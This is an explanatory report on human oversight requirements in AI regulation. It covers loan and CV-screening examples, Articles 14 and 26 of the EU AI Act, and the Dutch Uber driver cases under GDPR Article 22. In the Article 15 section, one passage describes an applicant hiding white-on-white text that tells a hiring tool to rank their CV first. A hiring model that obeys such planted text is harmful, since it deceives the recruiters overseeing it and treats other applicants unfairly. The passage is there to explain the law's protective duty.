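# Human oversight requirements in AI regulation: what the rules ask for and how organisations meet them

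## What human oversight means and where the person stands

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a competent person reviews, challenges, approves or intervenes in a process or decision that involves an AI system. The Jersey Financial Services Commission, the island's financial regulator, uses nearly these words in its *Guidance on the use of AI in Jersey's financial services sector* (2026). Lawmakers and supervisors ask for oversight where software helps decide who gets a loan, a job, a welfare payment or a diagnosis. They want someone in a position to catch the errors that remain after testing and good engineering.

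Human oversight takes more than having a person present. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe it as a deliberate activity for which an organisation has to appoint an overseer, train them and give them a place in its structure. They judge its success by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, distinguishes two terms that are often confused. Oversight is "meaningful" when the person takes a real part in improving decisions rather than just completing a formality, and "effective" when the results improve.

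### Four positions in one bank

A bank might use a model to screen loan applications. The model scores each application and recommends granting or refusing the loan.

With a human in the loop, a person must act before each output takes effect. For example, a loan officer sees the system's recommendation on screen, and no letter goes out until the officer signs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates this as the strongest form of control but also the slowest, with a tendency to become rubber-stamping as volume rises.

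With a human on the loop, the bank's model sends the letters itself while an employee watches its decisions. The employee can hold a letter, switch the model off, or override it, which means to disregard, change or reverse its output. The process stays fast, but it depends on the employee's attention, which fades when nothing goes wrong for a long time.

A reviewer may also step in after the decision, for example when a refused applicant complains and a member of staff with authority to change the result reopens the file. The weakness is that this review depends on a complaint. The EDPS points out that people do not always know that an automated system has made a decision about them, and those who do not know are unlikely to object.

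The board, or a credit committee on its behalf, decides whether the bank uses the model at all, for which loans, within what limits, and when to retire it. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) calls this ultimate authority "human in command"; others call it a human "over the loop". A board can govern a million decisions as easily as a thousand, but it may not learn of a run of wrongful refusals until months after the first one.

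Most banks would want several of these kinds of oversight at once. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends layering them according to the stakes. The committee approves the model, a monitor watches the ordinary loans, and an officer signs loans that are above a certain value or go to vulnerable customers.

### In the loop and on the loop

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation the person prevents unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons the person authorises grave actions, and in machine learning the person's responses help to train the model. Two people can therefore agree that a system needs a human in the loop but want that person to do different things.

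In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose replacing the picture of a loop with a question about cause and effect, namely whether a decision still results if the person does nothing. If not, the person is part of the decision process. Baum and Laux call this a human in the loop and compare the person to a gate. If the system produces its decision anyway and the person can prevent, change or override it, they call this a human on the loop and compare the person to a switch.

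They find the break in a well-known scale of automation from 2000. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. The scale treats this as one more step towards autonomy, but the person's role changes in kind, from approving an action to stopping one. In the bank, one refusal letter is sent only after somebody approves it, and the other is sent at five o'clock unless somebody stops it. If the officer is ill that day, letters behind a gate pile up and applicants wait, whereas with a switch every letter goes out without anyone having looked at it. A bank therefore needs to know which of the two it has built.

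People on the loop also differ in when they act. Some watch live and can catch a decision before it takes effect. Baum and Laux count this as real-time oversight even if the check comes hours later, as when a clerk reviews the day's letters overnight before they are posted. Others read logs or run weekly audits, which lets them correct how the system behaves in future. A third group sets limits in advance, as the bank's committee does when it caps the size of loan that the model may grant alone. Baum and Laux count this as oversight only if the committee can later revise the cap in light of how the model behaved; otherwise, they treat the cap as part of the system's design. The complaint reviewer fits their scheme less neatly, because that person reopens a single finished decision.

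Setting limits in advance matters most for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks through software tools, often without a person approving each step. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls approval of every action "impossible by construction" for these systems. That seems right for the hundreds of small steps in a long task, but an organisation can still require a person's approval for the few consequential ones, such as a payment.

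Baum and Laux also argue that oversight proper is always corrective, a claim many regulators would not accept as it stands. On their view, an officer who must click "approve" on every file is a component of the process, and if the officer clicks without thinking, there is no oversight. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts the same view. The JFSC, by contrast, counts mandatory human approval as one end of the range of oversight. Organisations have to satisfy their regulators, so in practice they follow the wider definition. The narrower one is still useful because it explains how a firm can involve a person in every decision while nobody checks the model.

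Often the same employee fills both roles. The bank also expects the loan officer who signs each file to notice when the model starts to go wrong. Baum and Laux see a conflict here, because doing the work makes the officer more familiar with the system but reduces their critical distance from it. They suggest that the bank put an independent overseer at a higher level, or design the screen to show where the officer's judgement differs from an outside benchmark. The second measure targets automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

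A gate or a switch works only if the person can use it. According to Gaube and colleagues, overseers can monitor a system only if they get the right information in time, can notice what matters in it, and read it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is feasible in the circumstances. An officer who sees the word "refuse" without any reasons lacks the information to monitor the system. Another officer may have all the information but be unwilling to intervene because management counts overrides as lost productivity.

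### Overseeing decisions and overseeing the process

The loan officer checks only the model's outputs, such as whether a particular refusal is right. Other questions concern the management process around the model, including who approved it and for what use, how the bank tested it, who tracks its performance now, and who can withdraw it.

Gaube and colleagues make a similar distinction. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. Systemic oversight covers a system's behaviour across many outputs and may lead to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties.

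Some faults show only from the second viewpoint. The JFSC describes a lending model that gives comparable applicants different results for reasons that objective credit factors do not explain. An officer who reads one file at a time could miss this, because each refusal looks defensible alone. Someone has to compare groups of files, examine which features the model uses and check whether its training data represent the people who apply. Conversely, a model with excellent test results and complete paperwork can still misread one applicant's foreign income, and only a person looking at that application will notice.

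The management process also covers the decision to withdraw a system. According to the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a system that needs frequent human correction to avoid harm has a design fault, and organisations should not use it until they have dealt with the risk. If the bank's officers override a third of the model's refusals, they may be doing their job very well, but the bank should still reconsider whether to use the model.

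Splitting the work between levels creates a risk that each person will leave oversight to the other. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they tried out their documentation template on a hiring system, where writing down the roles showed that two people were formally in charge of oversight.

### Who answers for the result

Financial supervisors write more about outcomes than about the technology. The JFSC's main principle is that firms remain accountable for outcomes when they use AI, as they do with any other technology. Messages to customers must be accurate and fair whether a person or an AI wrote them. Similarly, a bank's duty to treat applicants fairly applies to the lending decision, however the bank makes it. Otherwise, the bank could avoid the duty by buying a model or by assigning an employee to oversee one. The EDPS warns against using human overseers this way to deflect accountability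 for what the system decided.

Accountability means having to answer for a result, and it rests with the bank even if no employee opened the file. Explainability is the ability to give the main reasons for a result in terms that suit the listener. An audit reconstructs a past decision, including the inputs, the system version, the output and any override. Oversight differs from these because the overseer can still change the outcome.

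Holding the user of a system responsible has its critics. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights objects that technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. Those organisations are often less powerful and badly placed to spot risks. The committee wants responsibility to sit with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. The objection is fair when a small lender buys a model it cannot inspect, but it does not mean that an applicant refused a loan should have to pursue the software company. A law can put duties on both the lender and the software company.

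The EU's AI Act of 2024 names two roles. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online text, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, except for private use. If a bank buys its loan model, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds a model for itself and uses it under its own name is both.

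### Statute, guidance and standard

Rules on oversight vary widely in legal force. A statute binds everyone within its scope, and authorities can penalise a breach. The leading example is the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The Act classes systems as high-risk because of what people use them for, and applies its strictest rules short of a ban to them. Credit assessment is one of those uses, and the National Law Review reports that the EU has postponed the duties for it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

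Supervisory guidance explains how an authority expects firms to meet duties they already have. The JFSC states that its guidance creates no new requirements. A firm may comply in another way, though it should expect to explain itself if something goes wrong. Guidance can still look much like law. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial supervisor, issued guidelines on AI risk in October 2026, with parts taking effect in October 2027 and October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

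A technical standard turns a legal requirement into specifications that an engineer can build to. Standards are voluntary, but in the EU there is a strong reason to follow them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards explains that once a harmonised standard is listed in the EU's Official Journal, a system built to it is presumed to comply with the law, and an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise. The presumption applies only to the parts of a requirement that the standard covers.

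In August 2026 the German standards institute, DIN, published the European standards bodies' draft on human oversight. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring. Judging by the names, all three are switches. The draft was open for public comment until 7 October 2026, and following a draft gives no presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. The companion standard on quality management, which concerns the provider's management process, is further along. The standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*, but the Commission must review and list it before it gives that presumption.

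### Security, resilience and continuity

Many of the same rules also cover cyberattacks and power cuts. Cybersecurity is the protection of systems and data against intrusion, theft and tampering. Operational resilience is an organisation's ability to keep its important services running through disruption, or to restore them in time. For the bank, that means people can still get a decision on a loan. A business continuity plan sets out how critical work will continue if a system, site or supplier fails. It normally includes a fallback, which is the manual, rule-based or other process that staff use when the AI system is down or they cannot trust it.

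An overseer can judge only what appears on the screen and in the logs, so an intruder who alters the model or its data can mislead even the most careful loan officer. Even when an officer is right to stop the model, applications keep arriving, so the service must be able to cope with the interruption, and the lender needs a plan that provides enough staff who remember how to assess loans by hand.

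## The EU AI Act: oversight designed into high-risk systems

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to build in the means for human oversight before selling the system. The deployer must then supply people who can use those means.

Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads CVs, compares them with a job description and gives each candidate a score from 0 to 100. A logistics firm uses it to fill ten depot manager posts, for which 800 people apply. The software company is the provider and the logistics firm is the deployer. The firm's recruiters get a ranked list and read the top 60 applications closely. If the tool scores a candidate too low and ranks them 400th, the recruiters will probably never open that CV.

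### Why the tool is high-risk even with a recruiter in charge

AI systems can be high-risk either because they are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, or because their intended purpose appears in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas including education, policing and border control. The list also covers recruitment, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example.

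Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a recruiter's involvement has no effect on whether Annex III covers the software company's tool. Even if the tool only makes suggestions and the recruiter takes every decision, its purpose is the same. The Commission adds that a provider cannot leave the high-risk category simply by adding a requirement for human involvement. Otherwise any provider could avoid the duty to make oversight effective by promising some oversight, however poor.

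In one European Commission example, very close to the logistics firm's tool, a system ranks candidates for recruiters, who may review or override its recommendations. The system is still high-risk because its scores are a primary input to the decision. In another example, a system checks applicants' backgrounds and sorts them into low, medium and high risk. Caseworkers formally review the files, but an employer may exclude "high risk" applicants before anyone reads theirs, so the review does not help them.

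Article 6(3) exempts some systems that Annex III would otherwise cover, on the ground that they do not materially influence decisions. To qualify, a system needs to fit only one of the four kinds of task listed there.

| Exempt task | Example from the Commission's draft | What would end the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Confirming a lawyer's registration with the bar | Scoring or ranking the applicants |
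| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed assessment | Proposing a substantially different result |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Auditing old hiring decisions on anonymised data | Profiling the recruiters who made them |
| Preparing for an assessment | Converting file formats, or sorting degrees into standard categories | Producing suitability scores |

The CV-scoring tool fits none of these exemptions, and Article 6(3) would not exempt it anyway, because it never exempts a system that profiles people. Profiling means automated use of personal data to evaluate things like a person's reliability or performance at work, and it is hard to see how a prediction of how well an applicant would run a depot would fall outside that definition.

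The European Commission accepts that human involvement can play a limited role in showing that a task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work. The order of events matters. If the recruiters grade all 800 applications themselves and software then flags comments that contradict the grades, the software is checking an assessment that people have already made. But if the software grades the applications first, the system is high-risk, however carefully the recruiters check the grades.

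The Commission would assess a CV reader, a matching module and a sorting module as one system if together they influence who gets an interview, so splitting the product into modules would not help the provider either. It applies the same approach to AI agents that carry out linked actions.

A provider that relies on an exemption decides for itself whether it applies. The provider must document its reasoning before sale, register the system in an EU database and show the documentation to the authorities on request. In July 2026 the EU removed the summary of the provider's grounds from the register entry, so a rejected applicant can look up which exemption the provider claimed but not why.

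An employer might also paste the CVs into a general-purpose chatbot instead of using a specialist tool. If the chatbot's provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. If the provider has clearly excluded them, an employer that turns the chatbot into a hiring tool can itself become the provider under Article 25. It would then have a provider's duties as well as an employer's.

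The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. Its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page gave 23 July as the deadline for comments. The Commission does not appear to have published a final version by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, treats the recruiter's role differently. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so the restriction does not apply when the recruiter genuinely makes the decision.

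### What the provider builds and what it leaves to the employer

In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 14 begins by requiring that high-risk systems be designed, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively for as long as they are in use. A company that makes recruitment software must still meet this requirement even if the recruiters who use it are trained.

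Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. For the CV tool, the most obvious risk is discrimination. This includes risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. A software company can foresee that some busy employers will reject everyone who scores below 50 without reading their CVs, even if the instructions warn against it. The company therefore has to design the tool with those employers in mind.

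Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the product where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the software company could design a screen where recruiters enter their own rating before they see the score, and it could instruct employers to have someone read a random sample of low-scoring CVs. The provider must identify measures of either kind before it sells the tool, so an employer that receives no oversight instructions should ask for them.

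Article 26 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets out the deployer's duties. The logistics firm must use the tool according to its instructions, although it may organise its own staff and resources as it likes. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and it must support them. A junior recruiter who understands the tool but needs a director's permission to depart from the ranking does not meet this requirement, and a senior recruiter with 800 applications to deal with by Friday probably doesn't either.

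Article 26 is stricter than the Act's general duty on AI literacy in Article 4. Since July 2026, Article 4 has required organisations only to take measures that support their staff's AI literacy, and they need not guarantee any particular level. Lawmakers left Article 26 unchanged. An employer that sends all its staff a short online course may therefore satisfy Article 4 and still have nobody competent to oversee the CV tool.

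### Five things the overseer must be able to do

Under Article 14(4), the provider must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand and monitor the system, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

Recruiters can understand the tool only if the provider tells them its limits. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to include the level of accuracy against which the provider tested the system, the circumstances that may create risks and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. If the provider tested the tool only on the CVs of office workers, the logistics firm needs to know that before using it to rank depot managers. The firm must then explain those limits to its recruiters, monitor the tool in use and make sure that the input data are relevant and sufficiently representative,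 as far as it controls them. If a recruiter notices that nobody with a foreign qualification has scored above 40, the anomaly is worth reporting to the provider, which is better placed to find out whether it has an innocent explanation.

The Act requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, not that they be able to resist it. Experiments on human reviewers test how far this awareness helps. The provider can help by showing uncertain scores as ranges and by avoiding green ticks that make a recommendation look like a finding. The employer controls the working conditions. It can warn recruiters about over-reliance, but the warning will have little effect if it also expects them to clear forty applications an hour. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, one expert says that people do not always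 judge AI decisions well, partly because it may be unclear how a model reached its result.

Even an alert recruiter can misread a score. A score of 62 might estimate how well the candidate would do the job, measure how closely the CV's wording matches the advertisement, or rank the candidate against the other applicants. Each meaning would justify a different response. The provider must give deployers the information they need to interpret the output, and its instructions must describe any technical aids for doing so, such as a list of the factors that lowered a score. The employer must make sure that recruiters use these aids and do not, for example, compare scores between vacancies if the scores have no common scale.

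A recruiter must also be able to override the ranking, or decide not to use the tool in a particular case. The software company should therefore make sure that moving a candidate to the interview list takes effect, and that the tool doesn't email a rejection before the recruiter can step in. The employer has to give recruiters real authority to override the ranking. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them, which gives a rejected candidate some chance of asking a person to review the decision.

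The last ability is to intervene in the system's operation or halt it with a stop button or similar procedure that leaves it "in a safe state". A safe state is harder to picture for recruitment software than for a machine. If a recruiter stops the tool halfway through a batch, it would presumably mean that the tool holds back unsent rejections, keeps every application and shows which ones it has scored. The provider has to design this, and the employer should decide who may stop the tool and whether recruiters will then read the remaining CVs by hand or extend the deadline. Under Article 26, an employer or other deployer with reason to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed, must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities.

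### Logs, breakdowns and attacks

Overseers and investigators also need to know what the system did. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor operation. The provider builds in the logging and explains in its instructions how to collect and read the logs. The employer must keep any logs it controls for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

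For a CV tool, these logs may not be enough to show that anyone exercised oversight. The Act does not expressly require them to record which recruiter looked at an application, for how long, or why they agreed with the score. An employer that expects to defend its decisions should keep its own record of reviews and overrides. Because a discrimination claim can arrive after six months, the employer may also have reason to keep the records for longer, though data protection law limits how long it can hold them.

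Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must make their systems as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and may do this through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. These plans concern the system itself, and Article 15 does not require the logistics firm to have a business continuity plan for hiring. If the tool fails for a week, the firm must rely on its own preparations to keep recruiting. Financial supervisors are more demanding about the services that banks and insurers provide.

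The cybersecurity part of Article 15 protects oversight by requiring the provider to take measures against manipulation that the person at the screen often cannot detect. For example, an applicant might add white text on a white background telling a hiring tool to rank their CV first. The recruiter sees an ordinary CV and a score of 97, and may have no reason to doubt either. An intruder could also alter the past hiring records from which the tool learned. A rule added in 2026 avoids some duplicate work by treating a high-risk system as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and meets the relevant conditions in that law.

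### When two people must check

The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by comparing features such as their faces with a database. A stadium might use such a system, where the law allows it, to look for banned spectators. Under Article 14(5), the stadium may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. "Separately" suggests that it would not be enough for a second guard to countersign the first guard's answer. Article 12 also requires these systems' logs to identify the people who verified the result.

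The requirement for a second check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A legislature can therefore remove the check for a whole category of police work, though an individual officer cannot waive it. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the strongest safeguard in Article 14 may be absent where people need it most.

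The logistics firm's tool does not identify anyone biometrically, so one competent recruiter is enough under the Act, even for a decision to reject an applicant.

### Human review of AI-written text

Human involvement can remove a disclosure duty under Article 50, although it cannot take a CV tool out of the high-risk category. Under that article, an organisation that publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. The duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

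If the software company publishes an AI-written article about youth unemployment, for example, it can leave out the label once an editor has reviewed the text and the company has accepted editorial responsibility. Both conditions are required, so the company must still label the article if an employee only glances at it and nobody takes responsibility for it. The difference from the high-risk rules makes sense because a reader can hold a named publisher responsible for the article, whereas a candidate ranked 400th gains nothing from a recruiter who never reaches that CV.

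The exception does not remove providers' separate duty to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way. Article 50 also does not specify how thorough the review must be, so a publisher would be wise to keep evidence of who reviewed the text and what they changed.

### When the duties apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the date when the high-risk rules start to apply to hiring tools. The original date was August 2026, which some press reports still give. The EU published the regulation on 24 July 2026. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

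| Duty | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling of AI-written text under Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

Hiring tools already on the market get a further concession. The Act will apply to a high-risk system first sold before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. The concession covers the type and model, so a software company that has lawfully sold one copy before the cut-off can keep selling identical copies to new customers. An employer could therefore buy an old CV tool in 2029, and neither the employer nor the software company would owe the duties in Articles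 14 and 26. However, companies update this kind of software often, and a significant design change ends the concession. The Commission's May draft still gives 2 August 2026 as the cut-off, so employers should rely on the adopted text.

The European Union's reasons for the delay include late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on providers' quality management, and the rest, including the one on human oversight, were still in development. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Commission was asked on 27 November to be more open about how these standards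 are developed. This matters because the standards bodies are working out much of what "effective" oversight will mean in practice.

### How effective is effective?

The main criticism of Article 14 is that it requires effective oversight without setting a measure of effectiveness. Suppose two companies sell CV tools with the same instructions, override function and stop button. When a tool wrongly gives a strong candidate a low score, recruiters notice seven times in ten with the first tool and once in ten with the second. Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate and no limit on the number of cases per reviewer, so it is unclear whether the second tool complies. The uncertainty could be expensive, because a provider or deployer that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

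*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments on how well oversight works. Both tools would pass a checklist that might cover only whether there is a stop button and whether recruiters have had training. An experiment would measure how many errors recruiters corrected when given applications that the tool had scored wrongly. This would show the difference between the two tools, but experiments take time and money, and the results might change with a different employer or a heavier workload.

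Defenders of the Act can reply that a single pass mark would make little sense for systems as different as recruitment software and border checks. They can also point to Article 9, which requires the provider to run a risk management system. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, adopt measures against them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the AI system against metrics and probability thresholds defined in advance and suited to the intended purpose. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail.

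This reply is right that the measure should vary with the use, and a provider can set one under Article 9. The software company could decide, for instance, that trial recruiters must recover at least 80% of the strong candidates its tool wrongly ranks low. But Article 9 does not clearly require such a test. A company might measure only the accuracy of the scores and treat the recruiters as an additional safeguard without testing how much they help. It also chooses its own threshold, and an authority may review that choice only after the tool is in use, because providers of hiring tools normally carry out the conformity assessment themselves. The provider also cannot know how tired or hurried a customer's recruiters will be.

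Standards could narrow the gap, although a standard might prescribe how to test oversight without setting a pass mark. The Commission must also issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and, since the Omnibus, on the deployer's duties in Article 26. Its draft guidelines on classification may indicate what it will expect. Under the draft, a system that detects patterns in past decisions qualifies for the exemption only if any human review that follows is meaningful and comprehensive and takes account of what the first assessor considered. That describes good review reasonably well, but it includes nothing an inspector could measure. Organisations can also consult the *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14 from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, and Cornelia Kutterer of Université Grenoble Alpes told the IAPP that they can look to the GDPR for guidance.

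For now the criticism holds, because the law has provisions under which a measure could be set, but nobody has yet set one for human oversight. The logistics firm can still produce its own evidence. It could ask experienced recruiters to read 50 of the 740 lower-ranked CVs without seeing the scores, and count how many of those candidates they would have interviewed. It could also run a known-error test, mixing a few deliberately misranked applications into the recruiters' normal work to see whether anyone moves them up.

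## The Uber drivers' case: when human review of a decision counts

The AI Act does not specify how good a human check must be to count as effective. Dutch judges faced a similar question in 2023 under an older law, the GDPR, after Uber removed four drivers from its platform for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its employees had made each decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal accepted this for one driver but not for the other three.

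### Two employees in Kraków

Uber told each driver in a message that it had deactivated their account for fraudulent activity and that the decision was final. Only one of the four messages gave details of what the driver had done, according to *Uber judgment*, an account of the ruling by the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati.

Uber described a two-stage process. First, software called ERAF looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of Uber's operational risk team then made the final decision, and internal protocols required them to examine other facts before confirming or ruling out fraud. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, an entry in a collection of labour cases, records that the team worked in Kraków and that Uber said it investigated every case by hand.

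The Amsterdam District Court heard the case in March 2021. Uber said that two employees had to agree before it removed a driver, and the court accepted this as meaningful human involvement, according to van Helden (2021) in *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*. The drivers appealed.

### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. EU authorities treat it as a prohibition, so a driver does not have to object first. It applies when three conditions are met.

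There must be a decision about a person. Closing a driver's account is clearly one, but it is harder to say whether a score or a risk flag is.

Article 22 applies only if the organisation based the decision solely on automated processing, which includes profiling. EU Law Analysis (2021), an academic blog, noted after the first ruling that this condition was the main dispute in the drivers' case. Under the EU data protection authorities' guidelines, in a passage reproduced by Zwenneblog (2022), a Leiden University law blog, a decision falls outside Article 22 if a person reviews the process and takes other factors into account in the final decision. The person's part must be more than symbolic, so a company cannot escape Article 22 merely by having an employee press a button, even though a literal reading of "solely" would allow it.

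Finally, the decision must have a legal effect on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Appeal found both in the drivers' case. Uber had ended its agreement with each driver, and none of them could go on working through the app.

Even then, the organisation may be able to rely on an exception. VinciWorks, a compliance training company, lists three: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. The conditions are stricter if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health or religion.

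Article 22 does not apply to a decision if a person genuinely takes part before it is made. Reviewing a decision afterwards, at the driver's request, is a safeguard for automated decisions that an exception already permits, so a company cannot use that review to prove that a person took part in the original decision.

### Why three drivers won

On 4 April 2023 the Court of Appeal reversed the District Court's finding on human review. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions about three of the drivers, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted those drivers or given them a chance to respond. Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, quotes the court's conclusion that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act".

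WageIndicator reports that Uber's evidence included no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team spoke to a driver after a warning and a temporary block, then used that conversation to decide whether to remove them. If the team had cleared even a modest share of flagged drivers, Uber could have given the number as a much stronger answer to the claim that its staff confirmed whatever the software found.

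The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed him or her before the deactivation, which nobody disputed. The court considered this enough to make real human involvement plausible. The standard is not especially high, since an interviewer can treat the conversation as a formality too. But an interview can bring out information the software lacks, such as a road closure that explains a detour.

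The court held that Uber had to show what its employees contributed and had failed to do so. It did not hold that two employees with a protocol can never provide meaningful review, or that a company must interview everyone before an adverse decision. In BDK Advokati's reading, the reviewer must be authorised and competent to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The protocol Uber described would meet much of that standard if the staff really followed it.

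### The order to explain

The drivers had also asked Uber how the automated decisions worked, and Uber refused, saying an answer would expose trade secrets and help fraudsters. The court rejected this argument for the same three drivers. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. The court accepted that the law limits the right to a copy of one's data, but found no such limit on the right to know about automated decision-making. It also considered a complete refusal disproportionate to the harm that unexplained dismissals cause.

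On 5 October 2023 the District Court held that Uber had not complied with this part of the ruling in the case of two drivers, from the UK and Portugal, and owed them €584,000 in penalties. A further €4,000 would fall due each day until it complied. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by ADCU, the union that supported the drivers, Uber was penalised because it had supplied more information about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic, but nothing meaningful about the profiling or the factors behind it. The order required Uber to disclose those factors and their relative weight at an aggregate level.

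The Dutch Supreme Court does not appear to have ruled on the case since, so the 2023 judgment remains the main Dutch authority on what a human reviewer has to contribute.

### The 2026 fine

Much of the recent commentary on Uber concerns a different case. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, announced a fine of €824,990,000 for making unlawful automated decisions about drivers and telling drivers too little about them. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority, explains that the case began in 2020, when a French human rights organisation complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. The incidents date from 2018 to 2022.

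The authority objected to Uber's systems temporarily blocking drivers for suspected fraud, and blocking drivers with low customer ratings, temporarily at first and permanently if the ratings stayed low. According to CNIL, no human took part in these decisions. Unlike the 2023 court, the authority therefore had no employees' work to judge, so its fine reveals little about how much review is enough.

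Uber disputes part of this. It said fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never permanently removed a driver for fraud without human review, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It denied ever automating permanent removals. It also called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. In a statement carried by ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), Uber said it had discontinued the policies years ago.

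The authority treated the temporary block as a significant decision in itself because the driver cannot earn while it lasts. If a driver is defrauding customers, a platform does have good reason to block the account at once and investigate afterwards. A later review might restore the account, but no person had taken part in blocking it.

Baum and Laux place human oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act on the loop, and note that lawyers widely read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a human in the loop. A platform that suspends drivers first and reviews later has put its reviewers on the loop. It might have good oversight in the AI Act's sense and still need an exception under Article 22 for each suspension.

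Uber has appealed, and the amount of the fine may well change. No court had made a final decision when the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, published *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* on 8 October 2026. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, a trade press report, puts the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, against a legal maximum of 4%. It adds that courts have annulled, or companies are contesting, close to 40% of the value of all GDPR fines announced so far.

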